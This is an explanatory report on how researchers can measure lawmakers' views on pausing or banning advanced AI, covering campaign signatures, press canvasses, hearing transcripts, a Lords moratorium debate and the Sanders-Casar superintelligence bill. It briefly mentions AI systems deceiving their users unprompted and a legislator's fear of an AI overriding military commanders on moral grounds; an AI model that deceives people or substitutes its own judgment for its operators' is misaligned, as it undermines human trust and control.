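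The figures in the table are minimum shares of parliamentarians willing to sign, because those who had not signed include people ControlAI never asked. Any of the more than 600 MPs who had not signed may have refused, ignored an email or never received one, so a missing signature does not show that an MP was an opponent.

### What lawmakers said in private

García Martínez's accounts of the conversations are more informative about officials' thinking than the signatures are. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools such as ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Parliamentarians were surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive their users have not been programmed to do so. Some assumed that only a conscious or evil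 system could scheme against anyone.

Several of the objections she met were not about whether AI was dangerous. One parliamentarian said that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would step in, because "that is what boards are for!" Others were defeatist, asking how governments that had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something as powerful as AI. Some suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. Another parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what they could do about the danger.

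A survey on support for a pause might record all of these people as opposed or unsure, though each would need a very different argument to change their mind. The defeatist may be as frightened as someone campaigning for a pause. The person who trusts company boards has a factual belief that evidence could change, and the one who asked what to do may have been looking for something to support.

García Martínez also found that meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians mostly felt similar, though she had expected them to differ. She thought that a background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology mattered more than party. This is a campaigner's impression, and her sample leaves out politicians who declined to meet her. But it is consistent with the small party differences that pollsters found when they asked MPs about regulators.

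This account comes from one person's memory of conversations in which she was trying to persuade. She published no transcripts or counts of how many people raised each objection, and she chose her examples to train other advocates. The most believable parts are those least flattering to the campaign. If four in five lawmakers knew little about AI, many of the signatures were based on a single briefing by people who wanted a particular answer. Some of those opinions may have been as short-lived as the non-attitudes Converse found among voters. ControlAI could check by having someone independent ask the signatories again a year later.

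### When journalists ask

Journalists who canvass politicians ask everyone on a list the same questions and publish the named answers. The method is fast and produces good evidence of what politicians are willing to say in public. When Axios canvassed possible Democratic presidential candidates in August 2026, it asked whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." It also asked whether they backed a moratorium on AI data centers and whether they worried that regulation could cause the United States to lose the AI race.

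The first question was about restraint, but its wording was ambiguous. Hardly any politician would defend building machines that humans cannot control, and a politician who thinks companies can control their systems could say yes without wanting any development to stop.

Nearly all of those who replied avoided the question about Sanders's call, many by talking about data centers instead. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly said there should be no data centers "in communities that don't want them", and the offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centers in three states. Khanna responded to Sanders's proposal by saying he had discussed AI with the Pope and that the technology should follow the principles of a papal encyclical.

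Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing the idea. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said, before calling for a plan to meet America's energy needs. His remarks leave unclear whether he was willing to pause AI development or only the construction of data centers.

### Coding a refusal

When people do not answer such a canvass, it is better for a researcher to code what each person did before guessing why. Sorting them all into "no position" would discard that information, and treating them as opponents would assume views they may not hold.

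| Code | Rule | Example from the Axios canvass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Accepts or rejects the proposal, or sets conditions | Possibly Emanuel |
| Different question | Gives a position on something else | Kelly's spokesperson, on where data centers should go |
| Referral | Points to an earlier text | Senator Chris Murphy's office, which cited his post about a trip to Silicon Valley |
| Stated refusal | Declines to comment on the proposal | Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff |
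| No reply | Does not respond at all | Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg |

Two people should code the responses separately, and Emanuel's response shows why. The researcher should also record whether the politician or an aide replied, how long they had to reply, and which questions they answered. A press office that ignores every question may just have been busy. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff told Axios that she was leading the data center moratorium bill in the House, but declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology. He had time to reply and willingly discussed restricting data centers, so his refusal was specific to Sanders's idea. It still does not show whether Ocasio-Cortez opposes the idea or likes it but considers it too risky to endorse.

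Silence favors one interpretation only if people who hold that view are more likely to stay silent. Suppose 30% of the hopefuls privately support a halt, and that 95% of these supporters would avoid the question, compared with 80% of everyone else. The probability that a silent politician is a supporter is then

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 34%

Her silence raised the estimate by only four points, because nearly everyone was avoiding the question. If Axios asked 19 people and only one answered, and did not endorse the halt, the number of private supporters could be from 0 to 18.

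Asking again later can show whether a refusal was due to timing. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a data center moratorium, and most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected it. By August 2026, candidates of both parties were calling for pauses in their own states. The pollster Adam Carlson speculated to Axios that the presidential hopefuls were waiting for the November midterms before taking clearer positions on AI. If so, some who avoided the question in August should be more willing to answer it now.

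## Text analysis of hearings and speeches

Politicians who avoid a journalist's question about halting AI may still discuss it in hearings and debates, which are transcribed. When Axios asked Senator Cory Booker about a halt, his office pointed to a bill on data centers' energy costs. Booker had been more forthcoming at an earlier Senate hearing, where he said of AI that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*).

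Researchers turn hearings and speeches into data by counting words, labeling passages or estimating speakers' positions. These methods don't require anyone to answer a questionnaire, and they can cover years when nobody ran surveys. But politicians are speaking in public, often on subjects someone else chose. Most research on how politicians talk about AI covers jobs, innovation, ethics or China. It is hard to find published counts of how often members of Congress, the British Parliament or the European Parliament mention superintelligence, loss of control or a pause in AI development.

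### Building the corpus

A corpus is the collection of texts a researcher analyzes. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, while Leach used six Senate hearings. Researchers can use a large corpus to compare parties and countries, while a small one can be read closely.

Researchers usually find relevant speeches by searching for keywords. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a speech that mentions only chatbots or superintelligence, while a search for "algorithm" would return many speeches about social media. Chueri and Törnberg also had to search in many languages.

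Official transcripts are published late, so word counts can understate how much policymakers discussed AI in recent months. The printed record of the Senate Commerce Committee's 10 September 2025 hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), has a production stamp from February 2026. Someone counting words in printed hearings could mistake that five-month delay for a loss of interest in AI.

The researcher next separates members' words from witnesses'. This is easy in Senate transcripts, which label each senator's remarks with "Senator" and a name. In House transcripts, "Mr." may introduce either a member or a witness, so she has to check each name against the attendance list. She also has to remove page headers, line numbers and witnesses' written statements.

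At a hearing on competition with China, transcribed in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described the race to superintelligence as "humanity against time". Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, warned that America could fail if its fears "slow our momentum such that China overtakes us". A program that treated the transcript as one text would record both alarm about superintelligence and opposition to slowing down, although neither statement came from a member of Congress.

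Members also borrow claims from witnesses. Leach found that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that the company hoped to build tools that could help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

Even a correctly labeled speech may contain someone else's words, because aides have long drafted speeches and politicians now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before 2021 and trained a program to distinguish them from machine-written versions. When they ran it on newer texts, it detected a steady rise in undisclosed machine writing from 2022 onward.

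The study covered written statements and motions, so it does not show how much of what politicians say aloud comes from a chatbot. Members are still responsible for machine-written speeches they read out, but if many of them use the same few chatbots, stock phrases such as "existential risk" could become more common without any change in members' views.

### What a keyword count misses

The simplest analysis is to count how often a word appears and divide by the number of speeches. Anyone can check the result, but it doesn't show what the speaker meant. For example, a politician who uses the word "existential" may be asserting that AI is an existential threat, reporting that others think so, or making fun of the idea.

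The statements in the table come from several sources. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, collected remarks by members of Congress. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quoted what Representative Jill Tokuda said at the hearing where Beall testified. Parallel Parliament (2026) carries the transcript of the House of Lords debate in which the Bishop of Hereford spoke.

| Speaker | Words | Use | Contains "existential"? |
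|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Brad Sherman, on a species smarter than ours | "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." | Asserts the danger | No |
| Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz | Experts "say that it's an existential threat to humanity" | Reports others' view and suggests listening | Yes |
| Rep. Jill Tokuda, on a witness's testimony about superintelligence | "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" | Reports a witness's view and seems to accept it | Yes |
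| Rep. Nancy Mace, on falling behind China | "all other risks will seem tame by comparison" | Ranks China above other dangers | No |
| Bishop of Hereford | "potentially catastrophic implications for employment" | Refers to jobs | No |

A search for "existential" would find the two politicians who were reporting someone else's view but miss Sherman, who stated the danger most directly. It would also pick up mockery, such as a member joking that the only existential threat in the committee room was the coffee. Adding "catastrophic" would bring in the bishop's remark about employment.

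Politicians, including ministers, can raise concerns by reporting an expert's warning without fully endorsing it. On 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked the British government when it expected superintelligence. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. His answer shows that the government was willing to mention the forecast, but not whether ministers believed it.

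### Reading by hand and by machine

Hand coders label passages using a codebook, as interview researchers do, and can recognize jokes and claims repeated from someone else. To measure attitudes toward restraint, they might record whether the speaker considers the danger serious, wants development slowed, thinks slowing is possible, and sets any conditions. But at two minutes a speech, one person would need about 50,000 hours to read Chueri and Törnberg's corpus.

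A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One group might contain "superintelligence", "extinction" and "control", and another "wages", "skills" and "training". The program then estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. This can reveal subjects the researcher did not think to look for, but it does not identify a speaker's position on them. Supporters and opponents of a pause use many of the same words, so the model will probably put their speeches together.

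Scaling methods try to estimate positions. In one of them, Wordscores, a researcher starts with reference texts whose positions she already knows. Suppose she gives a speech for a pause a score of +10 and a speech against one a score of −10. If "catastrophe" appears eight times per thousand words in the first and twice in the second, its score is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = +6

The program scores every word this way and averages the scores of the words in each new speech. The average is a rough ideal point, an estimate of the speaker's position on a policy scale. A speaker who says that fears of catastrophe are overblown still gets +6 for the word "catastrophe", which moves her estimated position toward the side she is arguing against.

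Wordfish, a related method, needs no reference texts. It places speakers on a scale based on the main pattern of differences in their word use. In speeches about AI, that pattern could reflect support for restraint, but it could equally reflect differences between ministers and backbenchers or between defense and health committees.

A language model can follow a codebook and take context into account. Chueri and Törnberg validated a model's coding before using the model to label the speeches in their corpus that were about AI and work. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a more amateur project, used one model to search for statements by every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

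The author concluded that about 20 members took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 others, so the results leave out more than a quarter of Congress. The author checked some scores and found them reasonable but noisy, but gave no error rate. The list of 20 includes Representative Eric Burlison, alongside his statement that AI will probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet could also say this, so the quote alone doesn't show that he takes AGI seriously.

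### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Researchers can correct a total for a program's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Suppose a program flags 8% of speeches as expressing fear of losing control of AI. The researchers hand-code a random sample and compare the results. The program's sensitivity, the share of fearful speeches that it flags, is 0.70. Its specificity, the share of other speeches that it correctly leaves alone, is 0.96, so it wrongly flags 4% of them. If p is the true share of fearful speeches, then

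0.08 = 0.70 × p + 0.04 × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.66 = 6%

Out of 1,000 speeches, about 61 express fear, and the program flags 42 of them. It also flags 38 of the 939 that don't. Nearly half of the flagged speeches are therefore false positives, even with a specificity of 0.96. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which speeches the program misclassified, so it cannot correct an individual legislator's score.

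The corrected figure is also uncertain. If the researchers estimated specificity from 200 hand-coded speeches that did not express fear, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. With that error alone, the true share of fearful speeches could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

This problem is worse for rare subjects. Chueri and Törnberg found that even in 2026, less than 1% of parliamentary speeches were about AI and work, and speeches about pausing AI are presumably rarer. If 1% of speeches supported a pause, a program with the same error rates would flag 4.7% of all speeches, and only about one in seven of the flagged speeches would actually support a pause. Researchers can reduce the problem by first selecting speeches about AI, where support for a pause should be more common, and measuring the program's errors on those.

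Comparing parties requires measuring the program's error rates separately for each one. Suppose 10% of each party's speeches express fear, but Republicans more often do so while talking about China, which makes the fear harder for the program to detect. If it catches 80% of the Democratic speeches that express fear and 60% of the Republican ones, and wrongly flags 4% of the rest in both parties, it will flag 11.6% of Democrats' speeches and 9.6% of Republicans', a two-point gap due entirely to its errors.

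### How politicians have talked about AI

Existing research suggests that politicians talk about AI mostly as something to promote or manage. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied 1,477 posts about AI that members of Congress wrote on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He looked for three frames, or ways of presenting an issue that stress some parts of it: innovation (economic growth), ethics (social harms and rights), and competition (the contest with countries such as China).

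Schiff listed keywords for each frame and counted a post toward every frame whose keywords it contained. Innovation appeared in 417 posts (28%), ethics in 413 (28%) and competition in 187 (13%). Over the three years, ethics and competition both rose from almost nothing, ethics to about half of Congress's AI posts and competition to about a quarter.

No frame covered extinction or restraint. The ethics frame grouped safety with bias, inequality and transparency, so a post about biased hiring software and a post about losing control of AI could both have counted as ethics. Schiff notes that a separate AI safety frame became more prominent later.

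He also tested whether members of Congress followed the public. He predicted the weekly number of congressional posts from their recent pattern and the volume of public posts about AI. When public posting was higher by one standard deviation, members posted 22% more than their weekly average. The link was clear for posts about innovation but not statistically significant for posts about ethics. A second analysis, of whether public posts came before congressional ones, also suggested that the public led.

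Schiff acknowledges that outside events could have prompted both groups to post. If members do talk about AI because the public does, a rise in speeches expressing worry about AI in 2026 may partly reflect more voters being worried.

Leach studied 15 hours of recorded testimony from the hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that people in the room seemed to share. She mentions no second coder in describing her method, so it is unclear how closely another reader's themes would have matched hers.

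She found that speakers described AI in three ways: as having enormous benefits, as impossible to stop, and as a means of promoting American values and staying ahead of rivals. By her count, ten of sixteen participants represented the technology industry, although she also says that 21 people testified. She mainly argues that senators adopted the industry's view of AI.

The theme of inevitability bears most directly on restraint. Leach quotes Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, as saying of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI companies to prospectors in a gold rush without law enforcement. Leach concludes that he was unwilling to consider slowing development, but his words don't show this, since someone who wanted a pause could also have predicted that it wouldn't happen. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists him among the members most concerned about safety,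 which makes it plausible that he saw the obstacle as political.

The quotes Leach presents show that senators from different states talked about AI in similar ways, but thematic analysis cannot show how many senators held each view. She also chose her examples to illustrate an argument about industry influence. A researcher looking for signs that senators were alarmed about AI could have organized the same transcripts around Blumenthal's remark that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away.

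Chueri and Törnberg's study shows more about how common different views are, but it covers only speeches about AI and work. They had their model label what speakers wanted government to do. Of these labels, 55% were for promoting AI through investment and adoption, 22% for regulation or restriction, 21% for training and 2% for compensating workers. Radical left parties most clearly favored restriction, while conservative, liberal and radical right parties mostly favored promotion.

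The label for regulation or restriction covers workers' rights, safeguards, limits on surveillance, taxes on robots and moratoriums. Support for restraint must therefore account for less than the 22%, probably much less, but the published categories don't show how much. Even a moratorium in this research might mean a halt to replacing workers with AI, which companies could comply with while training more powerful models.

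After accounting for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties as a threat. Governing may change what politicians believe, since ministers hear from different experts and are under pressure to deliver economic growth. But opposition parties also have a reason to stress dangers that the government is failing to address. Following parties as they move between government and opposition would help to show how much their language depends on whether they are in power.

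### What the convener chooses

The politicians who call a hearing choose its subject and most of its witnesses. On 3 March 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) lists the witnesses as executives from Rad AI, Siemens and Agility Robotics and a researcher from the Brookings Institution. Budd opened by calling innovation "the lifeblood of the American economy", according to his *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (2026).

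Nimitz Tech's (2026) summary of a Senate Commerce hearing describes a discussion of factory planning, warehouse robots and software that helps radiologists. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that the debate was deliberately steered away from doomsday scenarios. Few mentions of extinction in the transcript would be weak evidence that these senators were unworried, because the hearing was on a different topic.

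Six weeks later, members of two House Oversight subcommittees held the roundtable at which Representative Eli Crane asked about "engineering our own destruction". The Republican chairs, Eric Burlison and William Timmons, had promoted the event much as Budd had promoted his, so a wish to discuss the dangers doesn't seem to explain the difference. Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) presented AI dominance as crucial for national defense. At the event, Burlison urged leaders to embrace AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026).

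The conversation may have turned darker because the panel included not only company executives but also Beall, who had warned the China committee about superintelligence the year before. The news had also changed. According to the article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, many of those present worried about Mythos, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, had recently restricted because of its hacking abilities. Two events are too few to separate the effects of the panel, the news and the members themselves.

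Most of the members had concerns other than the "fears of 'destruction'" in the article's headline. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and Timmons asked about pornographic images. Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the role of AI in the war with Iran. Dave Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. A program that scored the speeches for "concern about AI" could give McGuire and Crane the same score, though McGuire worried about AI holding the military back.

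### Eleven speeches on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords discussed a question from Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, about what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Eleven people spoke, including the minister, and nine of them used the word "moratorium" or its plural. A keyword count would therefore show great interest in the idea but not who supported it.

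The table codes the speeches by hand, with separate columns for whether each speaker wanted a moratorium and whether they thought it could work.

| Speaker | Wants a moratorium? | Thinks it could work? | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt (Labour) | Yes, cautiously | Yes, citing arms treaties | International agreement and safeguards |
| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Yes, "highly desirable" | Not in the short term | Company reporting and audits |
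| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | Yes, "our only hope" | Hard to agree and harder to enforce | Moratorium and binding international rules |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | Not stated | No, "unenforceable" | Ethics commission and consultation on regulation |
| Bishop of Hereford | Yes, "the only safe way forward" | Not stated | International moratorium |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | No | Sees little chance of international agreement | A plan for regulating AI |
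| Baroness Foster (unaffiliated) | Yes | Yes, with verified commitments | Prohibition of superintelligence |
| Lord Patel (crossbench) | Unclear | No | Measured regulation and cooperation |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | Apparently | Yes, citing the ozone treaty | Stronger action from government |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | Not a one-sided one | Doubtful, since AI is easy to hide | Safety research and kill switches |
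| Baroness Lloyd (minister) | Not stated | Not stated | None, defends existing policy |

Six of the eleven seem to have wanted a moratorium. Only Stevenson clearly objected in principle, saying that the AI revolution "should certainly not be suppressed". Tarassenko and Patel argued that a moratorium would fail, and Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would keep going while the West stopped. A coder who recorded only support or opposition might have counted Neville-Jones as an opponent, even though she wanted a moratorium and blamed the Trump administration for making one impossible.

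Several of these codes are debatable. Hunt called on the government to "think through the need" for a moratorium, but also spoke of ensuring that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner". A strict coder could conclude that he wanted conditions on development more than a halt. Patel said he agreed with "the noble Lord", probably one of the earlier speakers, on moratoriums, but later said that they would not work. He had also said that he would deliberately take a different view because this could help the debate, so his speech may not match his beliefs.

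Clement-Jones said he had joined an international call for "red lines", which included prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public supported it. He never explicitly asked for a moratorium. He also said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A program could easily count those parliamentarians as supporting a ban, though the statement they signed does not mention one.

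The minister's speech is the least informative about the speaker's own beliefs, because ministers are expected to defend the government's position whatever they think privately. Baroness Lloyd described the work of the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, and said she could not speculate about further legislation. Her silence on the moratorium is weak evidence of her own view of it.

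Support for a moratorium crossed party lines, and Labour peers disagreed with one another in public, which suggests that their party was not dictating what they said. But the speakers had chosen to take part, and Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support, so the count of six supporters out of eleven can't be used to estimate opinion in the whole House.

The same problem affects counts over time. Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax of Cameron had opened another Lords debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Berger's question came five days after Hunt's debate. A graph of how often the word "superintelligence" was used in the Lords would rise sharply that winter, but a few committed peers can produce such a rise without their colleagues changing their minds.

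### Whether speeches can be believed

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park tried to measure how much members of Congress grandstand, which she defined as using a hearing to send a political message instead of gathering information. She had crowdworkers judge a sample of statements from House hearings, then trained a program to score the rest. Members with little power over legislation grandstanded more, including members of the minority party when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

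Democrats were in that position at the April 2026 roundtable. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place and predicted that in ten years "the house is on fire". Park's finding gives reason to suspect that he was partly attacking a Republican Congress. It explains less about Crane, a Republican who voiced his fear at an event his own party organized. A grandstanding score would not show whether either man was sincere, because people also grandstand about things they believe.

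Party leaders can also keep some views off the record. Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin, in *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate* (2015), argue that leaders control speaking time more tightly where voters mainly choose between parties, as in Germany. There, a dissenter can damage the party's image, so leaders have reason to let someone else speak. In Britain, where each MP needs the support of a local constituency, leaders give rebels more freedom to speak. The absence of speeches for an AI pause is therefore weaker evidence of opposition in a parliament where leaders choose the speakers. Comparisons across 33 parliaments may partly reflect differences in who is allowed to speak.

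Time limits restrict what speakers can say even when nobody is controlling the message. In the Lords debate, a government whip interrupted Neville-Jones to remind everyone of the four-minute advisory limit, and Tarassenko joked that it was too short for an intelligent speech on superintelligence. In four minutes, a speaker can support or reject a moratorium but has little time to explain who would verify it or what would end it, and supporters often differ on those conditions.

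One reply to these doubts is that insincere public statements still matter, because others can hold the speaker to them. Clement-Jones reminded ministers that in July 2024 they had promised binding regulation, and that they had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft law. Hunt told the Lords that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would favor a pause if other companies and countries joined, and added, "We should take him at his word."

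Speeches can commit politicians to a position, which makes them useful evidence of what politicians may later do, but not better evidence of what they believe. How strongly a speech commits a politician depends partly on how specific it is. A politician who has called AI scary can vote almost any way without contradicting herself. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi went further when he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that AI "should not be released until we know it is safe" and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. His statement was about releasing AI systems, so it did not commit him to slowing their development, but anyone could later check whether he introduced the bill and what it required.

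## Sponsoring and cosponsoring bills

Anyone can check Krishnamoorthi's promise of a bill against the public record. The member of Congress who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and colleagues who add their names are its cosponsors. Original cosponsors sign on the day of introduction, and others can join while the bill is in committee. The record dates every signature and covers every member, so researchers don't have to worry about response rates. But they must work out what each signature supports, because many AI bills don't address the pace of development. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar gave their colleagues a chance to cosponsor a pause.

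### Finding the bills and coding them

A researcher starts by listing the AI bills, usually from a keyword search or someone else's tracker. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of federal bills up to August, includes bills on deepfakes, elections, copyright and Medicare payments. One entry, the SCAM Act, is only loosely related to AI and has nothing to do with slowing it. The bill would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent fraudulent paid advertisements.

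The list then needs cleaning so that House and Senate versions of the same proposal count once and discussion drafts, which can look like bills, are excluded. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft on transparency and independent checks for frontier developers, includes the standard line about who "introduced the following bill" but leaves the committee's name blank.

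Next, the researcher codes each bill by whether it would slow, pause, cap or ban development of the most capable systems if companies obeyed it. Keywords are a poor guide to this. A search for "moratorium" would find CongressDocket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, but that bill's moratorium is on state laws that restrict AI. A search for "artificial general intelligence" would find Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604*, which would set up a steering committee at the Pentagon. The bill described in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* would prohibit certain AI models, but only in federal agencies.

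Several other bills respond directly to the dangers of advanced AI without slowing its development. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes two bipartisan bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would produce guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that these guidelines would be voluntary.

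| Bill | Main effect | Restrains frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders-Casar) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Yes |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Stops construction of new data centers | Indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and lets government step in over catastrophic risks | Only in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models | No |
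| Stop Rogue AI Act | Publishes voluntary guidelines for AI agents | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Bars federal agencies from using certain models | No |
| Senate Bill 2604 | Creates a Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence | No |
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act | Blocks certain state AI laws for a time | No, and it could remove limits |

The data center moratorium is the hardest bill to code. Sanders introduced it alone on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). It would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from Sanders's office, cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and remarks by company heads who said they would slow down if others did. The sponsors evidently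 meant to slow AI. But companies could go on training models in existing data centers, and a member could cosponsor the bill because her constituents are angry about electricity costs. Giving such bills a separate code is better than counting them as full restraint.

Finally, the researcher records who signed each bill, on what date and with whom. A count of AI bills would omit most of this information. Suppose one member cosponsors a dozen bills on deepfakes, scams and task forces, and another cosponsors only the Sanders-Casar bill. The first would appear twelve times as active on AI, though only the second has supported restraint. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whether they had sponsored AI legislation, a question that has the same flaw if used to measure worry.

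### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House companion, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors had announced the bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. That day, Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) wrongly reported that Sanders had already introduced it, with Casar as "co-sponsor". Casar sits in the House and so cannot cosponsor a Senate bill.

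The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News. Companies could apparently keep released models online but not improve them.

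This pause has no fixed end date. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong it by understaffing the department, and one who liked them could try to end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Some existing systems deceive their users, so this clause might apply to them.

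After the pause, developers would need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence, but would not delay its own pause until it reached them. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause on those terms.

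A cosponsor therefore endorses slowing down, but also a new cabinet department, federal licensing, long prison sentences and going first without China. Her signature is good evidence that she is willing to support restraint publicly, but a colleague who wants a pause could object to any of the other provisions.

The bill's definition of superintelligence also changed between announcement and introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, defined it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human ability across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, the system had to exceed human ability across most domains. The first version would ban AI that only equals people at many things, arguably including some products already on sale. Anyone who endorsed the proposal in between was endorsing this broader ban, so researchers should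 record which version each supporter saw.

The Standard names Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona as another original backer of the bill in the House. With the two sponsors, that makes two Democrats and an independent who caucuses with them, too few to show how far support extends. A full count by party and chamber has to come from Congress.gov, the official record, which adds cosponsors as they join.

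The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In early November, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the legislation was still in committee. If neither chamber acts by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, both bills expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

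### The poll behind the bill

The sponsors could cite public support before they introduced any legislation. On 9 September, Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

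Common Dreams paraphrases the question, so its account does not show whether voters heard who had proposed the bill, what opponents thought of it or what the penalties were. All of these could strongly affect voters' answers. Republicans might react differently to a "Sanders bill", and some voters who liked the idea of a pause might not want engineers to go to prison over it.

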